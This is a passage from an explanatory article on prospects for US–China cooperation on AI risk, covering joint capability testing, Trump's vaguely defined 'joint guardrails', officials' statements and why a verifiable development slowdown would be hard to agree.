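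Joint tests for dangerous capabilities look riskier by the same criteria. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one, and its results show where the model is strong. The two governments could still compare how they organise such tests without sharing the questions. Bessent may have meant this by "best practices".

Earlier cooperation on nuclear security shows that even useful exchanges can be fragile. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together to protect nuclear material from theft. The work ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. An exchange on AI would face similar pressure, since the White House has accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale.

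The study covers technical risks, so it cannot show that either government is willing to cooperate. It is useful because it separates subjects that officials often discuss together. A government can refuse to share its models and still help design a lock or an alarm that both countries would use.

### Agreeing to talk without agreeing to slow down

Trump went further than a dialogue on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, explaining that the technology "may be too super". This was at least a change of language, since two months earlier he had refused to slow AI development. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The day before, he had told NBC that both presidents favoured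 at least some minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (2026).

Trump's officials have been clearer about what they do not intend. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On the day Trump announced the guardrails, Bessent, who is in charge of the talks about this shared danger, said that competition with China would not affect the promise on military AI. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

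Bessent also holds the companies responsible for runaway agents and said in September that they "can slow down anytime they want to". The companies say they need the government's help to slow down. If Washington leaves the decision to the companies while they wait for its help, development will not slow, even if both think it is too fast.

An agreement to slow down would also be much harder to design than an incident channel. A government loses little if its rival ignores a warning, but it could lose its lead if it pauses while its rival continues in secret. The two sides would have to decide what to limit, such as computing power or the use of AI to develop better AI, and how to check compliance. They have no agreed method for checking, and any inspection would have to protect military and commercial secrets.

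Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to accept limits. He still sees the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure that could help each government understand the risks.

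Supporters hope the dialogue will change what the two governments believe. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first step was a conversation about how each country sees the dangers and what it can do at home to reduce them. If Chinese officials concluded from technical evidence that loss of control was a practical problem, they would have less reason to see every American proposal as a trap. If American officials saw that their Chinese counterparts were worried too, they would have less reason to assume that China would use any pause to overtake them. For now, neither government has promised the other anything that would prevent it from training a more powerful model as soon as it has enough chips.
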